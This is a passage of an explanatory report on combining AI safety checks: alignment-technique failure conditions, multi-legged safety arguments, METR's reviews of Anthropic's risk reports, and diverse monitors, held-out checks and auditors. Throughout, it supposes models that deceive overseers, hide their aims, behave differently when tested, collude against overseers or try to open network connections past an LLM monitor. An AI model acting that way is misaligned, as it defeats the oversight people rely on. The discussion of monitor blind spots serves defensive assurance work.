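Dung and Mai drew up a similar table for alignment techniques, which are meant to prevent unsafe behaviour rather than detect it. They chose seven techniques:

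- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training* teaches a strong model from a weaker supervisor's labels.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activity and strengthens or weakens them.
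- *Scientist AI* is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

For each technique, they judged whether each of seven conditions would create a real chance of failure. In the table below, "cost" means that developers are unwilling or unable to give up what the technique requires, which is often performance. "Capability" means that AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly. "Deception" means that models start pretending to be aligned early in training. "Collusion" means that AI systems work together against their overseers. "Spillover" means emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly. "Judging" means that evaluating work is not much easier than doing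 it. "Generalisation" means that a model extends its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
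| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training overlap the most. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Any one of five conditions could therefore make all three fail. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone would be very risky.

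Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, because Scientist AI is meant to remove the model's goals instead of training it to have good ones. But a Scientist AI system would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better than any two of the cheap techniques do. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

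The table is based on the two researchers' reasoning, not experiments, and they call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. They also count a condition as a failure mode if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure. A "yes" could therefore mean a 5% or a 95% chance, so the table can't be used to calculate φ.

Some entries in the table also conflict with the paper's text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text describes extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear.

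These differences affect which conditions could defeat all seven techniques. In the table, dangerous generalisation and high cost are the only pair that clearly threatens all of them. If we follow the text in the three places where it differs from the table, there are three such pairs. One is early deception and extreme capability, which many researchers would expect to occur together.

### Arguments with two legs

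A *multi-legged argument* supports one claim with two or more lines of argument, or legs, each with its own assumptions, evidence and reasoning, in the hope that if one leg fails, another will hold. For example, a British defence standard suggested one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. Sometimes the legs differ only in who prepared them.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence a second leg of an argument adds. Their example is a safety system meant to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the system many times, and an *oracle* decides whether each response is correct. In the verification leg, they prove that the system meets its specification.

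The two legs share a weakness. A wrong specification makes the proof less useful, and it also makes a wrong oracle more likely, because the oracle needs some account of what the system should do. Littlewood and Wright represented this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Theirs has six variables:

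| Variable | Directly linked to |
|---|---|
| The system's true probability of failure | The specification, the test result, the verification result |
| Whether the specification is correct | The probability of failure, the oracle, the verification result |
| Whether the oracle is correct | The specification, the test result |
| The test result | The probability of failure, the oracle, the decision |
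| The verification result | The probability of failure, the specification, the decision |
| The decision to accept or reject the claim | The test result, the verification result |

In this network, the proof and test results are not independent even when we know the system's true probability of failure. Both depend on the specification, so a favourable proof can still be evidence about the test results. The results become conditionally independent once we also know whether the specification or the oracle is correct.

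Littlewood and Wright focused on the case in which testing finds no failures and verification succeeds. An expert expresses beliefs about that case as 12 numbers. For one reasonably plausible set of beliefs, adding verification cut the doubt about the claim to a third of what testing alone had left. A 10% doubt, for example, would fall to 3.3%. Littlewood and Wright warn against simple calculations such as multiplying two separate doubts of 10% to get 1%.

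They also found that a fully supportive second leg can lower confidence. An invented example with the same kind of network shows one way this can happen. Of 1,000 possible systems, 900 have a correct specification and 100 have a wrong one. Engineers derive the oracle from the specification, so the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is. A correct oracle passes every safe system and 5% of unsafe ones, while a wrong oracle passes every system.

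Verification is difficult, so against a correct specification it succeeds for 40% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. But the wrong specifications leave out the most complicated requirements, so verification against them succeeds for 90% of systems, whether safe or unsafe.

| | All systems | Passed testing | Passed testing and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, safe | 720 | 720 | 288 |
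| Correct specification, unsafe | 180 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong specification, safe | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong specification, unsafe | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Share unsafe | 23% | 7.1% | 12.1% |

On its own, successful verification would reduce the share of unsafe systems from 23% to 15.9%. After successful testing, however, it raises the share from 7.1% to 12.1%. The proof makes it more likely that the specification was too simple, which would also make the tests worthless. Here one further favourable result is enough to lower confidence, whereas in the earlier example of biased police line-ups, confidence fell only after several witnesses had agreed.

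A second favourable result lowers confidence whenever unsafe systems that passed the first check are more likely to pass the second than safe systems that passed the first. This follows from Bayes' theorem. In this example, 78% of the unsafe systems that passed the first check also pass the second, compared with 43% of the safe ones. If verification succeeded for only 40% of systems with a wrong specification, the share of unsafe systems would fall slightly, to 6.4%.

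Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the beliefs of real experts would produce this effect. Their network is also simpler than most real cases. For instance, it assumes that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, an assumption that an AI developer could rarely justify.

### What can be bounded when dependence is unknown

Few developers could fill in even 12 numbers with confidence, and the dependence between assumptions is harder to estimate than the assumptions themselves. But developers can calculate limits without knowing the dependence. How useful these limits are depends on whether a conclusion needs all its subclaims to be true or only one.

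Bloomfield and Rushby describe two simple rules for a conclusion that needs every subclaim. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. If they may be correlated, confidence in the conclusion is at least 1 minus the total doubt, where the doubt in each subclaim is 1 minus the confidence in it. For example, eight independent subclaims with 95% confidence each give 66% confidence in the conclusion. Eight doubts of 5% add up to 40%, so confidence is at least 60% however the subclaims are correlated. It can't exceed 95%, the confidence in any one subclaim.

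Such limits are called *Fréchet bounds*, and they also exist for cases where either of two subclaims would be enough. The table shows both cases for two subclaims with 90% confidence each.

| What the conclusion needs | Confidence if independent | Confidence if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims | 81% | 80% to 90% |
| Either subclaim | 99% | 90% to 100% |

When a conclusion needs both of its subclaims to be true, assuming that they are independent is almost the most cautious choice, and positive correlation would only raise confidence in the conclusion. When either subclaim is enough, assuming independence can understate the doubt about the conclusion by a factor of ten. An unexamined assumption of independence therefore does the most harm in an argument with several legs, which is of this second kind.

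Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply the product or the sum of doubts at every step of a safety case, but they no longer recommend this for general use. Both rules reduced confidence at each level, so the main claim always ended up with a very low figure that hardly depended on what the argument was. In their new method, they first ask why a step has several subclaims, then treat the subclaims differently depending on whether they are diverse, divide the circumstances between them, are nested, or accumulate.

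*Diverse* subclaims address the same concerns in different ways, so confidence can rise as the argument moves up from the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that engineers both test and check by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Suppose testing has an 80% chance of ruling out a certain fault and static analysis has a 70% chance. If the two methods succeed independently, the chance that at least one rules out the fault is 94%. If static analysis succeeds only where testing also does, the chance stays at 80%. If their successes overlap as little as possible, it is 100%. An assessor who knew that both methods succeed together 60% of the time could calculate the chance exactly, as 80% + 70% − 60% = 90%.

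The same approach gives a limit for the invented eight-item case. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model behaves differently in tests, a 20% chance that it can hide its aims, a 10% chance that the judge is incompetent, and a 30% chance that the staff are not candid. If these are independent, the chance that all eight items fall is 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3), or about 2.2%.

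Independence is doubtful here, because a model that is good at recognising tests may also be good at hiding its aims. If it could hide its aims in half the cases where it behaves differently in tests, the chance that every item of evidence fails would be about 5%. The items can all fail only if the assumption about tests is false, which has a 10% chance, so the chance that they all fail can't exceed 10% however the assumptions are related. If they all fail, the assessor is left with the estimate of risk they had before seeing any evidence.

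### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real argument with several legs. Part of its case that the risk from misaligned models is low is the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this:

| Source of the evidence | Anthropic's wording for misalignment of this kind |
|---|---|
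| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any one subclaim, so it depends on how independent the subclaims' errors are. The errors have some obvious links, because one company produced all the evidence and a mistaken belief about how training shapes a model could affect more than one subclaim. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment, and could weaken the evidence from experience with earlier models if that experience came partly from similar tests. The report also includes a review by Claude, which shares much of its provenance with the models being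 assessed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It would correspond to the outside review in the invented table, which also rests on the developer's evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

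METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

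Anthropic's and METR's judgements that the risk is low are not independent, since both rest on the same evidence. METR's review was more useful for its disagreement about the reasons. Anthropic's argument relies on several claims, including that its models have limited ability to act covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would reduce the harm. If METR is right, the argument depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so one false assumption, that the models are no more capable than they appear, could undermine most of the case. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Developers also keep trying to make models more capable, so limited capability will become a weaker reason for confidence even if it is a sound one now.

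METR had more evidence of its own in earlier reviews. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's February case that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Evidence that the developer did not produce can make the smallest defeating set larger, which a second reading of the developer's evidence can't do.

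Closer access brings a different problem, because the assessor may not be able to publish the evidence it saw. In November METR published a longer assessment, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from this that some evidence was withheld, but they can't check whether the withheld evidence has a common source.

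Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems before the reviewers reach any conclusion. In its first search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used AI agents to go through roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic's staff found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling material for METR.

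Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October review was hardly deferential, which is evidence against the worry that METR goes easy on Anthropic. But people who share an office and a professional circle may also share assumptions, which neither side would notice by criticising the other's report.

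### Do the numbers give false precision?

In the invented case, nobody can measure the 10% chance that the model behaves differently in tests. One objection to calculating with such figures is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers had serious concerns about how the seals in its rockets would perform in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

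People can also misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Anthropic's "somewhat unlikely" could mean 10% to one reader and 40% to another. Bloomfield and Rushby present their own numbers as subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus. They calculate these numbers only after checking that the argument is logically sound and examining possible objections. The numbers then help an assessor compare arguments and find which evidence most affects the conclusion.

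If a safety case gives no figure for dependence, its readers still have to make an assumption about it when they combine the evidence. Treating eight favourable items as eight separate signs of safety assumes that their errors are unrelated, while treating them as one sign assumes complete overlap. Moving from four subclaims of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to a conclusion of "very unlikely" also assumes some independence, even without a figure. If the safety case states its assumption, others can at least dispute it.

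This reply supports giving a range more than a single figure. In the invented case, a developer could report that the chance of every item falling is about 2% if the assumptions are independent and at most 10% if they are not, without knowing how dependent they are. But the upper limit is only as accurate as the estimate behind it. If the true chance that the model behaves differently in tests is 30%, the limit is also 30%. A developer who distrusts all such estimates can still publish the smallest defeating sets, because finding them doesn't require probabilities.

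## Which changes make checks fail separately, and what do they cost?

The best check to add is the one that catches the largest share of the cases that existing checks miss. Suppose check A misses 10% of unsafe cases. Check B misses only 5%, but A misses all of those cases too, so A and B together still miss 5%. Check C misses 30%, but its misses are unrelated to A's, so A and C together miss only 3%.

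In this example, A catches nothing that B misses, so a developer who adopts B could drop A without losing any protection. If C's misses are also unrelated to B's, B and C together miss 1.5% and are the best pair, even though the developer started with A.

C may still be the wrong choice if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them unsafe, and A misses ten of the unsafe ones. Adding B would catch five of those ten, and adding C would catch seven. If B wrongly flags 0.5% of safe actions and C wrongly flags 2%, B adds up to about 500 false alarms a day and C up to about 2,000. Choosing C would therefore catch two more unsafe actions a day but raise about 1,500 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action can do and how long a false alarm takes to resolve.

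### Six possible changes

Each of these changes removes something that checks share, but none removes everything.

| Change | What the checks no longer share | What they may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | Weights and some training methods | Public training text, hard cases | The other model may be less accurate |
| Another kind of mechanism | One way of recognising danger | The specification, the list of known threats | Often weak on unfamiliar cases |
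| Separately written test data | Particular gaps and wrong labels | The definition of harm | More writing and labelling |
| Blinded teams | Each other's opinions | Training, source material | Repeated work |
| Checks kept out of training and selection | Tuning to the same tests | A proxy, signs that a test is under way | Fewer tests to improve the model with |
| Outside auditors | An employer with a stake in the launch | The developer's evidence, common tools | Fees, delays, access to secrets |

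Changing the vendor is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Kohli compared pairs of judges from the same model family with pairs from different families. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe cases, the difference Kohli found would lower the share that both miss only from 5.0% to 4.5%. If the other vendor's judge missed 12% instead of 10%, the gain would disappear.

Adding a check that uses a different mechanism can help much more, as Yang found when pairing fixed rules with an LLM judge, but only if the check works on the cases in question. Yang's rules missed about 6% of unsafe actions in familiar test sets and 53% in an unfamiliar one. If a judge missed 10% of unsafe actions independently of the rules, the two together would miss 0.6% in the familiar sets and 5.3% in the unfamiliar one. Pairing that judge with a second judge that also missed 10%, with a correlation (φ) of 0.4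 between their misses, would reduce the combined miss rate to 4.6%, so the second judge would be a better addition than the rules on the unfamiliar cases.

### Separately written test data

Developers use test data to improve checks as well as to measure them, and improving two checks on the same data can make them more alike. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood describe a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

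Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 kinds of unsafe request, independently, so they both miss ten. Their developers then test each filter on half of the 1,000 kinds and fix every miss they find. Each filter now misses about 50 kinds, but the number that both miss depends on the choice of tests:

| Test data | Kinds that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| The same half for both filters | 5 |
| A separate random half for each | 2.5 on average |
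| Opposite halves | 0 |

The amount of testing and the two filters' own miss rates are the same in all three rows.

Separate data makes the filters' scores harder to compare, because one filter may have had easier tests. Developers also need to run both filters on identical inputs to measure how often they miss the same case. They can avoid both problems by improving the filters on separate data and measuring them on a common set that neither team has seen. But if both teams take their idea of harm from the same company policy, they may leave the same kinds of request out of their data.

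### Blinded teams

A team is *blinded* if someone withholds information that could bias its judgement, such as another team's verdict, the developer's explanation of a result, or the name of the model the developer suspects.

Blinding has support from the earlier experiments, in which models saw faulty code before testing it and radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. But those experiments don't show how much blinding would help teams that audit AI models.

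Blinded teams repeat each other's work and can't correct each other's misunderstandings, such as those that discussion revealed in *TASTE*. Teams can keep most of the benefit of both blinding and discussion by recording separate verdicts before they talk. An evaluator should save those first verdicts, because verdicts revised after discussion no longer show how often the teams err independently.

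### Checks kept out of training and selection

A *held-out* check is one that the developer never uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. The earlier example of 1,000 unsafe behaviours shows why holding out a check matters. Two checks each miss 10% of the behaviours independently, and training on a check removes 99% of the behaviours it flags. The developer can train on both checks, or train on one and hold out the other.

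| | Trained on both checks | Second check held out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviours left | 20 | 109 |
| Flagged by the second check | 9 | 98 |
| Missed by the second check | 11 | 11 |
| Developer's estimate of the number left | 10 | 109 |

The estimate in the last row is the number of flags divided by 0.9, because the second check originally caught 90% of unsafe behaviours. Training on both checks produces a safer model, but the developer underestimates the number of remaining problems by half. If one check is held out of training, more problems remain, but the developer can estimate their number accurately.

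A developer who sees 98 flagged behaviours will want to fix them. Once training has removed them, the second check is no longer held out, and the developer needs another one to measure the result. The supply of held-out checks is therefore limited. Choosing the model version with the fewest flags also uses up a held-out check, even if nobody trains on that check.

The example assumes that the two checks' misses were unrelated to begin with. If both checks count lies in staged conversations, training on one will probably teach the model to pass the other, even if the developer keeps that other check secret.

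### Pairing a complex check with a simple one

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) reports that regulators were not confident enough that the primary system would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so they accepted a claim of only one in 1,000. They licensed the plant after the secondary system was judged ten times as good as they had thought.

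The difference between the two systems suggested a new way to calculate their combined reliability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component *possibly perfect* if it is simple enough that it may never fail, however long it runs. For a complex channel paired with a possibly perfect one, where either can make the system safe,

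P(both fail on a case) ≤ P(complex channel fails on a case) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail on a case only if the complex channel fails on it and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. Imperfection is a fact about the simple channel as a whole, so it does not vary from case to case. If we know the two probabilities, learning that the complex channel failed on this case tells us nothing about whether the simple one is imperfect.
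3. The two events are therefore conditionally independent, and we can multiply their probabilities.

Two failure rates can't be multiplied in this way, because both channels may fail more often on hard cases. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by pessimistically assuming that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does, so the true failure rate may be much lower than their upper limit.

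An AI developer could pair an LLM monitor with a gate designed to block every outgoing network connection. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of attempts to connect, and there is a 1% chance that the gate has any flaw that lets a connection through. On average, at most one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

This average combines a 99% chance that no attempt ever succeeds with a 1% chance that up to one in 100 does. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is therefore at most about 1%. If each attempt instead had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success, that figure would be 63%. A channel that might be perfect is especially valuable when a system must survive many attempts.

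The gate can't detect whether the agent is lying, and probably no simple component can. The method doesn't apply to two LLM judges, since both are too complex for anyone to claim they are perfect. The gate could also be flawed in its installation as well as its code, as with the misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

### What the multiplication leaves out

An assessor rarely knows the two probabilities, and evidence about one channel can change beliefs about the other. For example, if the complex channel fails in testing, its designers may have misunderstood what the system had to do and given the simple channel the same wrong requirements.

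Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1−C) × P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

They suggest that 1 in 100,000 is a cautious but plausible value of C for a well-designed system. If the complex channel has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing and the simple one has a 1-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both chances to 1 in 10,000 would cut their product a thousandfold but only halve the total, because C would remain. Further work on the channels would then barely reduce the total.

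*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives limits for assessors who cannot say how their beliefs about the two channels are related. The simplest rule is to multiply the two claimed probabilities and add the two doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the complex channel fails on fewer than 1 case in 100,000, and 95% confident that the simple channel has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that both channels fail together on fewer than 1 case in 10 million.

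The same beliefs allow an average failure probability of about 5%, which is half a million times as high as 1 in 10 million. The two 5% doubts may concern the same circumstances, in which both channels might be worthless. If the assessor is certain that the complex channel fails on no more than 1 case in 1,000 and that the chance of an imperfect simple channel is no more than 10%, the upper limit on the average falls to about 1 in 100,000. A safety case that reports only "90% confident" and "1 in 10 million" would leave out the possibility that both channels are worthless in the same circumstances.

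### Machine-checked proof

One way to support a claim of perfection is to prove that a program meets its specification and have a computer check every step. A language model can write the proof, even if the same model wrote the program. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof. The checker is a small program that is itself verified.

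In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed that formal verification can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No human reviewer could read all of these lines, but people don't need to read them if the proof checker is reliable.

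The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs and look for crashes. Adding formal proofs was very useful because it caught bugs these tests had missed. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, reports that the project automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. While constructing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of these bugs, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

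But the proofs and the fuzz tests now share a specification. If a fuzz test never calls a certain function, neither fuzzing nor a proof based on that test will find a bug in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a function could still return a wrong answer without causing any of these.

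A specification from another source removes some of this overlap. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard for the data format. A gap in zlib's fuzz tests would not affect that proof, though an error in the standard would.

Getting the specification right therefore matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's own software into a formal language and produced 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits from the view that specifications need expert attention, but Ghanem's warning that code and proof can both conform to a wrong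 specification supports the same view.

Littlewood and Rushby do not treat a valid proof as a guarantee of perfection. Even for a simple, carefully verified channel, they consider a 1-in-100 to 1-in-10,000 chance of imperfection credible. In AI safety, proof is best suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that enforces permissions, because its requirements are fairly easy to state. Nobody has a comparable specification for a model that does not deceive its operators.

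### When developers silence a separate check

A check that can stop a system by itself can also stop it unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the benefit of a second shutdown channel depends on how often danger arises, but the harm from its false alarms does not. If danger is rare, false alarms can outweigh the extra safety unless the second channel is very precise. This creates pressure to ignore the second channel unless the first one also signals danger.

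Two of an Airbus A340's four engines stopped partly for this reason on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed fuel transfer, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The one in use had a fault that prevented it from sending commands to the pumps.

A separate monitor could also generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably meant to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer had more sensor data and could estimate the fuel level more accurately. The monitor's warning therefore depended on the same flawed assessment of the fuel computers' health. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the monitor trigger the warning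 by itself.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by letting an LLM judge overrule any alarm from a set of rules. That would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss every unsafe action the judge misses, just as it would without the rules. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer preserves more of the protection but takes up the reviewer's time.

### Outside auditors

In December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

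It is also unclear what the controls must cover. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) says these areas are not yet fully defined.

An auditor that the company chooses and pays may want to keep its client, even if it has no stake in the launch date. As with METR's reviews of Anthropic, an auditor adds more by gathering its own evidence than by only reading the developer's, but gathering evidence takes more time and closer access to the model.

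Common standards could lead auditors to make the same mistakes. If a standard required every auditor to use the same test set and LLM judge, a second audit would add little. A shared definition of harm could leave the same gap in every audit.

The argument for standards is that they can make weak auditors better. Without a minimum standard, companies can also choose a lenient auditor, and readers can't compare one audit with another. If two auditors use their own methods and each independently misses 30% of serious faults, 9% of those faults get past both. If a common standard cuts each auditor's miss rate to 10% but raises the correlation between their misses (φ) to 0.4, 4.6% get past both. At that miss rate, the standard reduces the share of faults missed by both unless φ exceeds about 0.89.

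If the auditors were already better, the standard could do harm. If two independent auditors each miss 15%, together they miss only 2.25%. A standard that cut their individual miss rates to 10% would make the pair worse if it also raised φ above about 0.14. Standards are therefore most useful while auditors are inexperienced, and the argument for variety gets stronger as they improve.

The effect of shared errors also depends on whether the auditors examine the same model. Suppose each of the six companies has a model with a serious fault, and each company's one auditor has a 10% chance of missing it. If the auditors' errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one fault is missed and a one-in-a-million chance that all six are. If the auditors always make the same errors, both chances are 10%. Shared errors are therefore less harmful than independent ones if a single unsafe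 model could cause a catastrophe, and more harmful if society could cope with one failure but not six at once.

A standard could reduce this conflict by specifying what auditors must report and leaving them free to choose their methods. It could require each auditor to disclose which models, data and tools it used, and to keep a record of its verdict on every case. The standards body could also give all auditors the same models with secretly planted flaws and measure how often two auditors miss the same one. It would have to replace those models regularly, because auditors who learned the flaws would tune their methods to them.
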